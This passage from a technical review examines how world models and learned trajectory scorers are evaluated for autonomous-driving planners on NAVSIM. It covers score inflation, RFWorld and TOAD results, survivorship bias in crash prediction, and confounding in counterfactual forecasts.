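Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) report a PDMS of 95.5 in *DriveTTO*, the highest in recent comparisons. They searched for trajectories that are rated highly by both DrivoR's scorer and the scorer of a second planner, ChainFlow-VLA. ChainFlow-VLA scores 94.8 by itself. They chose their settings partly on the test scenes, so the 95.5 needs confirmation on new recordings.

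### Why the leaderboard cannot settle the question

With standard training data, DrivoR leads WoTE by 4.8 points. Its progress subscore is 7.2 points higher, and progress makes up 5/12 of the weighted average, so this difference accounts for about 3 of the 4.8 points. Better forecasts might let a planner drive faster, but there are simpler ways to raise progress. Kirby and colleagues describe an optional training target that fits a longer stretch of the human's path into the same four seconds. Fitting five seconds of driving into four, for example, would make the target 25 per cent faster than the human.

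Training data also matters. DrivoR's best result uses 134,000 additional simulated samples, more than the standard training set. WoTE uses a LiDAR scan and refines a fixed set of anchors, while DrivoR has no LiDAR but has a view behind the car.

The image encoder probably makes the largest difference. Hydra-MDP++ and DriveSuprim, two scorers without a world model, have PDMS scores of 86.6 and 89.9 in a table by Wang and colleagues that is limited to ResNet-34, a small encoder. Kirby and colleagues list them at 91.0 and 93.5. These gaps of about four points are larger than the 2.4 points that imagined futures added in WoTE's ablation.

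The results overlap even when all the planners use ResNet-34. In the table by Wang and colleagues, planners without a world model score up to 90.0, and those with one score between 84.6 and 90.5. The planners still differ in their candidates and training methods.

### One memory for all candidates

RFWorld, by Wang and colleagues, is the planner that scored 90.5. They argue that a planner needs only information about the future that is shared across all candidate trajectories, not a separate future for each one.

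1. RFWorld combines camera images with current and earlier LiDAR data into a BEV grid. A transformer turns the grid into a shared memory, once per decision.
2. During training, a small network adjusts the memory for each of several future moments, and a decoder turns the result into a map. The loss compares this map with the true map for that moment.
3. When driving, RFWorld skips the maps. For each point on a candidate trajectory, it reads the memory at a few places nearby, combines these readings along the trajectory, and predicts the same kinds of reward as WoTE.

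As in WPT, all candidates share one forecast, so the forecast cannot show an oncoming driver braking in response to the ego vehicle pulling out from behind the van. On the first version of NAVSIM, this limitation does not lower a planner's score, because other road users repeat their recorded motion whichever trajectory the planner picks. The benchmark therefore can't measure the main theoretical advantage of WoTE's design, its ability to predict different reactions to different manoeuvres.

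Wang and colleagues compared RFWorld with WoTE on the same graphics card, after training both with 1,024 anchors.

| Planner | Candidates | NC | PDMS | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoTE | 256 | 98.4 | 88.3 | 37.0 ms |
| RFWorld | 256 | 98.8 | 89.6 | 35.1 ms |
| WoTE | 1,024 | 98.4 | 88.7 | 49.2 ms |
| RFWorld | 1,024 | 99.0 | 90.5 | 37.5 ms |

Training RFWorld took 8.7 gigabytes of memory, about a quarter of what WoTE needed. But at 256 candidates, the number WoTE normally uses, RFWorld is only about 2 milliseconds faster per decision. The shared memory helps mainly with larger candidate sets.

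Wang and colleagues attribute RFWorld's better driving scores partly to avoiding the errors that build up when a model predicts each step from the previous one. But WoTE takes only two such steps, and their direct evidence for this is a handful of selected scenes. RFWorld also uses earlier LiDAR frames and an extra loss that trains it to rank candidates by progress, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shared memory. In the closed-loop test Bench2Drive, RFWorld completed 31.36 per cent of routes successfully, the same share as WoTE.

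### Switching the forecast on and off

The ablation in RFWorld is a cleaner test. Wang and colleagues kept the encoder, anchors and training schedule fixed, and changed only whether the planner had the world-model transformer and whether it trained on future maps.

| World-model transformer | Training on future maps | NC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 98.7 | 95.2 | 83.4 | 88.9 |
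| No | Yes | 98.8 | 95.4 | 83.7 | 89.4 |
| Yes | No | 98.5 | 95.1 | 82.3 | 88.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 99.0 | 96.0 | 84.6 | 90.5 |

The transformer alone lowered PDMS by 0.5, but together with training on future maps it raised PDMS by 1.6, so a bigger network alone doesn't explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so differences of half a point could be chance. But PDMS rose steadily as they trained on more future moments, from 88.4 with none to 89.5, 90.0, 90.3 and 90.5 with two, four, six and eight, and such a regular pattern is less likely to be chance.

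This is good evidence that learning to predict the future improves a scorer on NAVSIM. It does not support imagining a future for every candidate, because RFWorld produces no future map when it drives. Without the transformer or the future maps, RFWorld scores 88.9, slightly more than WoTE scores with its imagined futures.

DriveFuture, which feeds a predicted future into the network that generates the trajectory, provides a second controlled test. On navhard, Hong and colleagues measured an EPDMS of 30.9 without future frames in training and 34.6 with them. Training the prediction to directly match the future scene's features gave 32.1, so the gain also depends on how the planner learns from future frames.

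All of these figures come from versions without a separate scorer. The main result of 55.5 uses a GTRS scorer, which makes no forecast, to choose among 100 proposals. Hong and colleagues do not publish a matched comparison, so other settings may account for some of the 21-point gap between 34.6 and 55.5, but the scorer probably adds several times the 3.7 points that the forecast adds.

### A learned selector on a frozen world model

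Improvements to the selection step can also be mistaken for benefits of imagination. In *Residual-Guided Lightweight Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Aware Trajectory Selection*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of RiskWorld, a planner with a world model that predicts collision and road risks, and replaced its fixed selection rule with a small network of 11,725 parameters. RiskWorld supplies 12 candidate trajectories for the next three seconds and describes each with 64 numbers for predicted risks, clearance, motion and navigation.

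During training, the selector picks a candidate and shifts it by up to a metre along the road and half a metre to the side. A formula then grades the shifted trajectory by its distance from the human's path, its progress and smoothness, and any collisions with recorded traffic. These shifts show the selector whether nearby trajectories would have been better. When driving, the selector ranks the original 12 candidates, with three quarters of the weight on the learned preference and one quarter on RiskWorld's predicted collision risk, and returns the top one.

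In an open-loop test on 5,119 nuScenes samples, the average distance from the human trajectory fell from 0.405 to 0.389 metres, and the collision rate barely changed. Wu and colleagues then corrupted the risk features that feed into RiskWorld's predictions, without retraining, by either swapping them between scenes or setting them to zero.

| Risk features | RiskWorld's error | Selector's error | Selector's lead | Collision rate, RiskWorld | Collision rate, selector |
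|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.405 m | 0.389 m | 0.016 m | 0.099% | 0.098% |
| Swapped between scenes | 0.500 m | 0.464 m | 0.037 m | 0.268% | 0.234% |
| Set to zero | 0.640 m | 0.570 m | 0.070 m | 0.282% | 0.249% |

Both methods got much worse, and their collision rates more than doubled, so both depend on the risk features. But the selector's lead over RiskWorld grew, which suggests that the lead does not come from better use of accurate risk predictions. More likely, the selector learned from the motion and navigation features which candidates human drivers tend to choose, since its training reward favours trajectories close to the human's.

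The size of the damage is harder to interpret because neither method had trained with the risk features set to zero, and zeros caused larger distance errors than risk features from the wrong scene. Some of it may therefore come from the unfamiliar input and not from the missing information. Retraining both methods without risk features would show more clearly how much the features contribute. The test also gave both methods the annotated positions of other road users and a map, which a car on the road would have to perceive for itself.

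### How much of the available gain a scorer captures

Better selection helps only if the planner's proposals include something better than its usual choice. In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both the possible improvement and how much of it their scorer achieved. The scorer is a vision-language model with a billion parameters. It receives the front camera image and a trajectory written as text, reasons about them in words, and outputs scores. It does not generate a future scene. Its training labels come from NAVSIM's rules, an added rule that checks whether the trajectory follows the navigation command, and a larger language model that judges whether the trajectory runs a red light or crosses a solid line.

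Chen and colleagues ran AdaThinkDrive, an existing planner, four times per scene to get four candidates. They compared the candidate their reward model chose with the one that had the highest PDMS in the simulator.

| Selection | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's single output | 98.4 | 97.8 | 95.2 | 84.4 | 90.3 |
| Reward model picks from four | 98.0 | 97.5 | 94.1 | 87.1 | 90.5 |
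| Perfect choice from four | 99.1 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 87.9 | 93.0 |

Choosing perfectly among the trajectories improves PDMS by 3.0 per cent, while using the reward model to choose improves it by 0.22 per cent, about 7 per cent of the available gain. The reward model achieves about three quarters of the available gain in progress, but it also selects more trajectories that cause collisions, leave the road or come too close to other vehicles, and these failures cancel most of the benefit.

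The model can judge progress more easily than collisions because progress depends largely on the trajectory's length, which is in the input. To predict a collision, it has to locate other road users in one image and anticipate their motion. On its own benchmark, it classifies collisions correctly 80.6 per cent of the time. If it is equally accurate for safe and unsafe trajectories, and 16 of 1,000 candidates would collide, it would correctly flag about 13 of them but also flag about 190 safe ones. With that many false alarms, a low collision score is weak evidence that a candidate is dangerous.

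The same reward model is more useful for training. Chen and colleagues used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning for an 8-billion-parameter planner, and the planner's PDMS rose from 85.6 to 86.8. Using the exact PDMS formula as the reward raised it to 87.9. The learned reward therefore produced about half the gain of the exact formula, perhaps because its random errors partly cancel over many training scenes.

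Choosing between two planners with ReSim's reward, which scores generated video, achieved about 57 per cent of the possible gain over always using one of them. The test included only scenes in which one planner failed and the other succeeded, so the candidates differed much more than four outputs of the same planner would. The result therefore doesn't show that video is a better basis for scoring.

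### What these benchmarks can and cannot reward

Most of these scorers are trained on the same rules later used to grade them. Testing with a different score only partly removes this overlap. The planner in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) trains on the components of PDMS and on driving direction, and keeps that objective when tested on EPDMS, but both scores include collisions, drivable area, near misses and progress. The rules can also miss the same mistake in both training and testing. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car that should move right to take a side road but continues safely straight ahead and still gets a high score.

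A high score on navtest does not guarantee a good result even on NAVSIM's own harder test. Rao and colleagues evaluated six planners on both tests.

| Planner | PDMS on navtest | EPDMS on navhard |
|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 94.5 | 54.6 |
| RAP-DINO | 93.8 | 38.6 |
| iPad | 91.8 | 36.8 |
| GTRS | 90.9 | 43.9 |
| Hydra-MDP | 90.8 | 41.2 |
| ZTRS | 87.1 | 46.2 |

DrivoR ranks first on both navtest and navhard, with a separately trained version for each. The other five rank in almost the opposite order on the two tests. ZTRS is last on navtest and second on navhard, with less progress than the others but fewer collisions in the follow-up scenes. A gain of one or two PDMS points from a world model could also disappear, or grow, on a different test. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) extends the question to how NAVSIM results relate to Bench2Drive results.

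The four-second horizon also limits how much imagining the future can help on NAVSIM. Suppose the ego vehicle pulls out to pass a long lorry and is still beside it after four seconds, with an oncoming car three seconds away. The plan can score well because the collision falls outside both the simulation and the near-miss check. A world model that predicted eight seconds ahead could detect the danger, but this would not raise its NAVSIM score.

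A PDMS close to the human score also doesn't mean that a planner drives almost as well as a human. DrivoR drives farther than the human drivers, which adds about 1.7 points to its score and partly offsets its failures. Its subscores correspond to about 110 test scenes with an at-fault collision, assuming all the collisions involve other road users, and about 380 with a near miss. The human drivers have neither, partly because NAVSIM discards scenes in which the human scored below 0.8.

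The search by Rao and colleagues scores 95.5, higher than the human drivers, but it still gets zero in 1.13 per cent of the scenes, or about 137 of 12,146. At four seconds per scene, that is about one serious failure for every six minutes of simulated driving. NAVSIM leaves out most easy scenes and its other cars don't react, so this isn't an estimate of the failure rate on real roads.

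## Tests of whether imagined futures are accurate

A NAVSIM score grades the trajectory a planner picks, so it doesn't show whether the future imagined for that trajectory was right. A direct test compares the imagined future with what happened. Recordings allow this comparison only for the trajectory the human drove, and nearly all of those drives ended safely.

Realistic video is weak evidence of accuracy. In *ReactDrive*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the part of their world model that predicts how other road users move. A standard measure of image realism improved slightly, from 23.64 to 23.47 (lower is better), but the other road users in the video strayed further from their recorded paths, with the average error rising from 1.03 to 1.14.

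### Crashes that the models leave out

The drivers who record training data resolve most dangerous situations before anyone gets hurt, so a world model trained on these recordings learns mostly from dangerous situations that ended safely. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison call this survivorship bias and measure it with dashcam videos of real accidents.

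One test used 100 videos from the accident dataset MM-AU in which the car carrying the camera crashes. Each world model received one image from shortly before the crash and the camera car's recorded trajectory, but nothing about how other road users would move. It then generated 25 frames, or about four seconds. People labelled each generated video as a collision or no collision, without knowing which model had produced it.

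The team tested Vista, GEM (a similar video model from 2025) and their own neutral world model, NWM. They also ran all three on ordinary clips to see how often the models generate a crash where none occurred.

| World model | Crash shown, starting 0.5 s before a real one | False crashes, ordinary MM-AU clips | False crashes, nuScenes clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% | at most 1% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | at most 1% |
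| NWM | 86% | 8% | at most 1% |

The difficulty of predicting far ahead can't explain the low figures for Vista and GEM, because the other vehicle is usually close and in plain view half a second before impact. In the three-part split, these failures are forecast errors.

NWM starts from a general-purpose video generator and is trained on nuScenes and MM-AU. About 41 per cent of its training samples show a crash. Its training loss also gives extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users. An ordinary loss weights every part equally, so sky, buildings and road surface outweigh the few pixels that show a collision.

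The ordinary MM-AU clips are used to check whether NWM simply associates dashcam footage with crashes. Its false-crash rate of 8 per cent (4 of 50 clips) suggests that it mostly doesn't, but the sample is small and the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 3 to 19 per cent.

### Four ways for a crash to disappear

The Wisconsin team sorted the crash-free videos that started half a second before impact into four groups:

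- The ego vehicle leaves its trajectory, for instance by stopping before the conflict.
- The gap stops closing, because both vehicles now travel at about the same speed or because the video freezes.
- The other road user changes speed or direction and avoids the collision.
- The other road user fades out of the picture.

For both Vista and GEM, the most common failure was the ego vehicle leaving its trajectory. This failure and gaps that stop closing together accounted for nearly two thirds of the 100 scenes. In one recording, the ego vehicle collides with a van crossing its path. In Vista's video the van vanishes, and in GEM's the ego vehicle stops. In another recording, the ego vehicle runs into the car ahead. In Vista's video that car keeps pace with the ego vehicle, and in GEM's it accelerates away.

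A developer could estimate the ego vehicle's motion from the generated video, compare it with the requested trajectory, and reject the video if the two don't match. An object tracker could flag a van that disappears in the middle of the road. An imagined driver who brakes or swerves just in time would be harder to identify as an error, because real drivers sometimes do this.

When the ego vehicle in the imagined video departs from the candidate trajectory, the scorer grades the wrong manoeuvre. If the candidate is to overtake a parked van but the video shows the ego vehicle stopping behind it, the overtaking candidate receives the score for waiting. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in GEM when they requested manoeuvres that differed from the recording, such as lane changes and braking. On Waymo scenes, GEM's imagined ego vehicle strayed more than five times as far from the requested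 trajectory as ReactDrive's did.

### What else could explain the gap

Unlike Vista and GEM, NWM trained on accident footage. The study set out to test this difference, but the models also differ in other ways, including the training loss. Training NWM on nuScenes alone would show how much of the improvement comes from the accident videos.

The trajectory may also reveal the crash. NWM receives it as four future positions, the first about 0.8 seconds ahead. When the video starts half a second before the crash, all four positions lie after the impact, so they may reflect a sudden stop or a shove to the side. NWM's training data contains thousands of crash clips with such trajectories. The team smoothed the trajectories, which weakens the clue but may not remove it. The same clue could have led Vista and GEM to show the car stopping early.

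The test also lacks near misses. MM-AU's ordinary training and validation clips come from the earliest part of an accident video, before anything unusual happens. A model that predicted a crash whenever another vehicle was very close could do well on both the accident clips and the ordinary ones. Clips in which a collision looked certain but didn't happen would show whether NWM can distinguish near misses from crashes.

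A planner chooses among trajectories before driving any of them, so its candidates can't contain traces of a crash. Tests of how it chooses are therefore more relevant to planning than the crash test.

### From missed crashes to wrong choices

For each candidate trajectory, the Wisconsin team generated a video and scored it with a fixed formula modelled on PDMS:

$$R=S\times\frac{5\,T+5\,P+2\,C}{12}.$$

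An object detector finds road users in the generated video, and a simple camera model estimates their distance from the ego vehicle. If none comes within half a metre, the safety factor *S* is 1. Otherwise it is 0.5 × *t*/4, where *t* is the time in seconds until the first such approach, so an approach after two seconds gives 0.25. *T* is lower the sooner a road user comes within one metre, and *C* measures comfort.

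The progress term *P* depends on another forecast video, in which the ego vehicle carries on as before. *P* rewards slowing down if that video shows a conflict and moving forward if it doesn't. A missed conflict therefore raises the score for driving on and lowers the score for braking. In one frame with a pedestrian dummy crossing the road, driving on scored 0.06 and braking scored 0.98 with NWM's videos. With Vista's videos, the same formula gave 0.75 and 0.59, so the planner chose to drive on.

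To test the choice on NAVSIM, the team took one trajectory from each of two planners, ExploreVLA and AutoVLA. They selected 200 scenes in which one trajectory had a PDMS above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. Each planner provided the better trajectory in half of the scenes. Choosing at random would score roughly 0.5.

| Videos used for the choice | PDMS | Right choices (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 0.637 | 58–66% |
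| NWM | 0.783 | 77–82% |
| Perfect choice | 0.959 | 100% |

The last column is estimated from the PDMS values, assuming the gap between the good and the bad trajectory is similar in every scene. It gives a range because the bad trajectories' average score could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2.

Both world models used the same formula and candidates, so the difference comes from the videos. This is the clearest evidence in the study that more accurate futures lead to better choices. The estimate for NWM is close to ReSim's 79 per cent on a different set of scenes.

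Better video might not correct all of the remaining wrong choices. NAVSIM also gives a trajectory a zero for leaving the road, but the formula has no term for this. Even with perfect video, the formula would score a trajectory that mounts an empty pavement as safe.

Two candidates also make the choice easier than it would be in a planner such as WoTE. Suppose that six of 256 candidates would crash, and that the world model misses each crash with a probability of 14 per cent, as NWM did half a second before impact. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous candidate looks safe is

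$$1-0.86^{6}\approx 0.60.$$

False crashes matter less with so many candidates. At a rate of 8 per cent, they would remove about 20 of the 250 safe ones, leaving about 230 to choose from.

### Six trials with a pedestrian dummy

The Wisconsin team also recorded six trials with a Ford E-Transit van on a controlled route. Someone pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across the van's path, in some trials from behind a parked vehicle, and a human driver braked for it. The van approached at only 2 to 4 metres per second.

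The researchers picked ten frames from each trial, five from before the dummy began to cross and five from while the driver was braking. For each frame, the world models compared braking with continuing to drive, and the driver's action counted as correct. Neither Vista nor NWM had trained on recordings from this van.

| Stage | Correct action | Vista | NWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing | Drive on | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
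| During the crossing | Brake | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

Vista's choices were not much better than always driving on, which would be right in every frame of the first stage and none of the second. NWM's three errors were all choices to brake slightly early, in the last frame before the dummy moved.

The result agrees with the NAVSIM test on real camera images, but the sample is small. The 60 frames come from six similar events, and five frames from the same approach are far from independent of each other. The researchers chose the frames by hand and digitally removed test staff from some of them. A human drove the van throughout, and the models judged the recorded frames afterwards. The models could not have driven the van because NWM takes about 23 seconds to generate one video.

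A simple rule might also have passed this test, for example one that brakes whenever a detector finds a person close ahead. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) compares a simple rule with a world model that predicts the positions of nearby vehicles instead of video. On 250 episodes of replayed real traffic, the world model detected 93 per cent of dangerous actions and raised false alarms for 10 per cent of safe ones. A rule that assumes every vehicle keeps its current speed and direction detected about as many dangerous actions, but raised false alarms for 17 per cent of safe ones. At the world model's false-alarm rate, the rule would have detected 85 per cent of dangerous actions.

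Learned prediction therefore helped, but much of the benefit was available without it. This makes Vista's 9 per cent on imminent crashes look worse, because simple extrapolation should reveal many collisions that are half a second away.

### What would have happened in a recorded drive

The papers on Vista and Drive-WM call their videos of alternative actions counterfactual. The term has a narrower meaning in the study of causation, where a counterfactual is what would have happened in one particular episode if someone had acted differently.

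Suppose a recording shows a red car pulling out of a side street while the ego vehicle approaches at a steady speed. An investigator asks what the camera would have filmed had the ego vehicle accelerated. The answer should include the red car pulling out, because it did. But a world model may receive only the video from before the red car moved, and whether the car pulled out cannot be determined from that video.

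Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, write the two questions as two probability distributions. Let *H* be the recording up to the moment when the actions diverge, *F* the rest of the recording, *a* the alternative action, and *Y* the resulting video. The hidden state of the world, *w*, includes things such as whether the driver of the red car is about to move off. Then

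$$p(Y\mid H,a)=\sum_{w} p(w\mid H)\;p(Y\mid w,a),$$

$$p(Y_a\mid H,F)=\sum_{w} p(w\mid H,F)\;p(Y\mid w,a).$$

Driving world models learn the first line, and the second is the counterfactual. They differ only in the evidence about *w*. If waiting cars pull out in 30 per cent of scenes that look like this one, a good forecast should show the red car pulling out in 30 per cent of its videos. Once the recording has shown the car pulling out, a good counterfactual should show it doing so almost every time.

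On a real road, nobody can repeat an episode with a different action, so Zhang and colleagues used the CARLA simulator. They built 186 cases in which a vehicle emerges from a side street, cuts in, or brakes ahead of the ego vehicle. They ran each case three times:

1. The ego vehicle follows its original trajectory and the event happens. This run serves as the recording.
2. The ego vehicle accelerates, brakes or stops, and the event happens as before. This run provides the right answer.
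3. The ego vehicle does the same as in the second run, but the event never happens.

All three runs share a history of 1.5 seconds and then continue for one second. An image network measures the similarity *s* between a predicted video *V* and the two possible outcomes. The recovered fraction is

$$\frac{\Delta(V)-\Delta(V_{\text{no event}})}{\Delta(V_{\text{event}})-\Delta(V_{\text{no event}})},\qquad \Delta(V)=s(V,V_{\text{event}})-s(V,V_{\text{no event}}).$$

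The score is 1 if the video is identical to the right answer, 0 if it is identical to the run without the event, and 0.5 if it is equally similar to both.

Vista scored 0.38, and DrivingWorld, which predicts video piece by piece much as a language model predicts text, scored 0.31. On average, their videos were closer to a world in which the event never happened. Both models scored lowest, at 0.29 and 0.25, on vehicles emerging from a side street, where the history gives the least warning.

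Zhang and colleagues then gave both models the missing evidence without retraining them. Their method estimates the distance of every pixel in the rest of the recording, places the pixels in 3D space, and redraws them as seen from the ego vehicle's new position. The world model fills in whatever the original camera didn't see. This raised the recovered fraction to 0.70 for Vista and 0.67 for DrivingWorld.

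The redrawn pixels account for almost all of the improvement. The scores were already 0.68 and 0.67 before the world models filled any gaps, and they stayed near 0.4 when the redrawn pixels came from half a second too early. So the experiment confirms that the models lacked information about the episode, but it doesn't show that they got better at predicting traffic.

It also can't show how people would react to the ego vehicle, because all the other vehicles follow a script. Zhang and colleagues justify this by limiting the prediction to one second, about as long as a driver takes to respond.

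### What a planner needs to know

A planner choosing its next trajectory must predict what may follow each action from what it can sense now, without the rest of the recording. The low recovered fractions are therefore a problem for accident investigations, but they don't by themselves suggest that the models would plan badly. If a car may or may not pull out, a forecast in which it does so in only some of the imagined futures may be exactly right.

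A planner needs to know what would follow if it chose an action, while recordings show what followed when a human chose it. The two can differ even when the scene looks the same. Statisticians write $p(Y\mid H,\mathrm{do}(a))$ for the distribution of the outcome *Y*, given the history *H*, when someone sets the action to *a* regardless of anything else. Zhang and colleagues note that this equals the learned $p(Y\mid H,a)$ only if the recorded action carries no information about the world beyond *H*.

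Human drivers often break this condition. Suppose 1,000 scenes with a parked van all look the same to the model, but the opposite lane is clear in 500 of them and a car is coming in the other 500. The driver can tell which, perhaps from a glimpse through the van's windows that is too small to show up in the model's low-resolution images. Drivers overtake in 400 of the clear scenes and 5 of the others.

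The model then learns from 405 recordings of overtaking, and the lane was clear in 400 of them (99 per cent). When a planner uses the model to predict what would happen if it overtook, nearly every imagined future shows an empty lane. But the planner can't see through the windows, so if it overtook in all 1,000 scenes, it would meet a car in half of them.

This is called confounding, where an unseen cause, here the gap in traffic, affects both the driver's action and the outcome. It is one way causal Goodhart can arise in a driving planner. More recordings of the same kind would only make the 99 per cent estimate more precise. A test on new recordings would not reveal the problem either, because the drivers in those also looked before they overtook. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues more generally that giving a model an action as input is not enough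 to identify the response to an action nobody took.

Confounding and survivorship bias both make risky actions look safe, but they need different remedies. Accident videos address survivorship bias by adding the missing outcomes. They don't remove confounding, because the drivers still chose their actions based on what they saw. Removing it requires either better sensors, which let the model see what the driver saw, or data in which something other than the driver's judgement picks the action. ReSim's clips from CARLA provide such data, because a program forces the car into a lane change or a collision.

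WoTE's simulator labels also avoid this problem. They include a score for overtaking even in scenes where the human driver waited, so overtaking gets a low score in the 500 scenes where a car was coming, though that score depends on the simulator's assumptions about the oncoming driver.

### Do imagined road users react?

*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) presents a model that forecasts a road user's motion with and without knowledge of another road user's planned trajectory. The difference between the two forecasts measures how strongly the two interact.

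Confounding affects this measure too. If people pull out mostly when an oncoming driver has already begun to slow down, a model may learn that pulling out makes oncoming drivers slow down. Its forecasts would be accurate on recordings, but a planner that relied on them would predict that drivers will make room even when they did not intend to.

ReactDrive, the model by Wang and colleagues, uses the scene and the ego vehicle's trajectory to estimate where the surrounding vehicles will go, then generates video to match. When the ego vehicle followed its recorded trajectory, ReactDrive kept the other vehicles closer to their recorded paths than five other models did. Its average error on Waymo scenes was 1.03, compared with 1.14 for the next-best model and 2.09 for Vista.

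No recording exists of trajectories that nobody drove, so Wang and colleagues asked people to judge pairs of videos. The judges preferred ReactDrive's reactions in 96.0 per cent of 623 comparisons and its picture quality in 91.8 per cent. Distorted or vanishing cars probably lowered the other models' scores on both questions. The judges could tell whether a reaction looked plausible, but not whether the driver in that scene would have reacted that way.

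Wang and colleagues also treat a lower rate of imagined collisions as better, and on Waymo they report 0.26 per cent for ReactDrive against 0.47 per cent for the next best model. This is hard to reconcile with the Wisconsin results. The test imposes lane changes, acceleration and braking on recorded scenes. Some of these manoeuvres might really cause a crash, yet a model that never predicted one would get a perfect score.

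NVIDIA's *BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026) generates a simplified overhead map along with the camera video, which makes the motion of other vehicles easier to learn. The paper shows a following car slowing down after the ego vehicle cuts in. A baseline that generated only the camera video sometimes made vehicles disappear at complex intersections. The evidence that these reactions are realistic also comes from human judges.

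Statistics from real traffic offer a more objective comparison. In *Making the World React Realistically*, Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran 288 difficult NAVSIM scenes in simulators where other vehicles respond to the ego vehicle. They measured when each vehicle began to react, how hard it braked or accelerated, and its relative speed afterwards, then compared the distributions with those in the real recordings.

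In World Engine, the strongest earlier system, vehicles began to react at about the right time, with a 95 per cent overlap between the simulated and real distributions. But they reacted about twice as hard as real drivers, with a median peak acceleration or deceleration of 4.7 metres per second squared compared with 2.3. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car braking at the simulated rate stops in about 21 metres, and one braking at the real rate stops in about 42. A planner's scorer trained on such traffic could overrate pulling out in front of an oncoming car, because the simulated driver would stop in about half the distance a real driver would need.

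Hu and colleagues reduced the overall mismatch by 85 per cent with their own traffic model. They trained it to match the same three statistics they used to test it, which partly explains the size of the improvement. Matching the statistics also doesn't guarantee that the right vehicle brakes in the right scene. A simulator could reproduce the distribution of braking exactly and still have the oncoming driver yield in scenes where a real one would have driven on.

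## Experiments that optimise the score and then inspect the driving

Another way to test a scorer is to optimise its score and then measure whether the driving improves too. The flaws this can reveal depend on which score is optimised. TOAD and DriveTTO, two search methods that run at driving time, look for trajectories that a learned scorer predicts will score highly. The high scores they find can come from the network's errors as well as from flaws in NAVSIM's formula. The planners ReCogDrive, NoRD and Qwen-Drive were instead trained with reinforcement learning on scores that a simulator computed by rule. Those scores contain no prediction errors, so any harm to the driving comes from the rules or from how the simulator executes a plan.

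### Searching against a frozen scorer

Most planners that score candidate trajectories do so once and drive the best one, even if all the candidates are poor. In *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) use the scorer to look for better trajectories near the one the planner chose. Their method, TOAD, leaves all network weights unchanged and searches with the cross-entropy method, which samples many options, keeps the best few and samples again around those.

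1. TOAD converts the planner's chosen trajectory into 16 numbers, an acceleration and a turning rate for each of eight half-second steps. These numbers become the centre of a normal distribution. Its width is half the spread of the planner's own proposals, with a small minimum.
2. It draws 64 random sets of 16 numbers from this distribution. A simplified model of a car turns each set into a trajectory, which rules out sideways jumps and other impossible motion.
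3. The scorer rates all 64 trajectories, and TOAD subtracts two penalties from each score.
4. The mean and the spread of the eight best sets define the distribution for the next round.
5. After the last round, TOAD compares the trajectory at the centre of the distribution with the planner's original one and returns whichever scores higher.

TOAD runs five rounds for most planners and 100 for those with a large fixed vocabulary. If *u* is a set of 16 numbers, $\tau_u$ the resulting trajectory and *S* the scorer, the search maximises

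$$J(u)=S(\tau_u)-0.5\,\lVert u-u_{\text{base}}\rVert^2-0.05\,C(u).$$

The middle term is the anchoring penalty, which grows with the distance from the planner's original numbers $u_{\text{base}}$. It keeps the search among trajectories that the scorer can probably score accurately. The comparison in step 5 leaves it out. *C* is the comfort penalty, which grows as acceleration, jerk or turning exceeds fixed limits. TOAD computes this penalty exactly from the 16 numbers, whereas the scorer only estimates comfort.

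If a planner's chosen trajectory passes the parked van with little room, some of the 64 samples will swing out slightly earlier or slow down a little, so the search can widen the gap. It is unlikely to replace overtaking with waiting, because such a large change to the trajectory would bring a large penalty.

### What the search gains

Xu and colleagues applied TOAD to seven planners and used DrivoR's scorer for all of them. DiffusionDrive needs LiDAR, which the follow-up scenes in navhard lack.

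| Planner | PDMS on navtest | with TOAD | EPDMS on navhard | with TOAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTRS | 86.9 | 89.0 | 48.1 | 49.2 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 | 92.2 | – | – |
| GTRS-A | 90.4 | 90.9 | 45.4 | 51.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 90.9 | 91.7 | 40.9 | 49.7 |
| iPad | 91.7 | 93.4 | 34.7 | 49.8 |
| RAP-DINO | 93.8 | 94.1 | 39.6 | 49.0 |
| DrivoR | 94.6 | 94.7 | 54.6 | 56.3 |

Only the DrivoR row isolates the effect of the search, because the other six planners also receive a new scorer. When Xu and colleagues let DrivoR's scorer choose among iPad's existing proposals, without any search, EPDMS rose from 34.7 to 45.6, which is nearly three quarters of iPad's total gain.

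Most of the improvement on navtest may not require search. For each of five planners, Rao and colleagues let DrivoR's scorer choose among the planner's 64 best proposals. For four of the five, this gave a higher PDMS than their own reproduction of TOAD. With ZTRS, for example, the PDMS was 90.6, compared with 88.6 for TOAD. One likely reason is that choosing again among the proposals can switch to a different manoeuvre, while TOAD stays close to the original one.

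The gains on navhard include safety. With TOAD, DrivoR's subscore for staying on the road rose from 91.6 to 94.0 in the follow-up scenes and its collision subscore from 92.3 to 93.6, while progress fell from 75.7 to 74.1. But some plans with higher predicted scores were worse. Across three planners, TOAD lowered the actual score in 21 to 35 per cent of navhard scenes, and by more than 10 points in 5 to 17 per cent. The worst cases included sideways manoeuvres in narrow passages and cars crossing ahead.

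Xu and colleagues also tested DrivoR with TOAD in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs recorded streets and renders new camera views as the car moves. HUGSIM's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a measure of safety and comfort.

| Source of the streets | DrivoR | DrivoR with TOAD |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI-360 | 17.7 | 18.4 |
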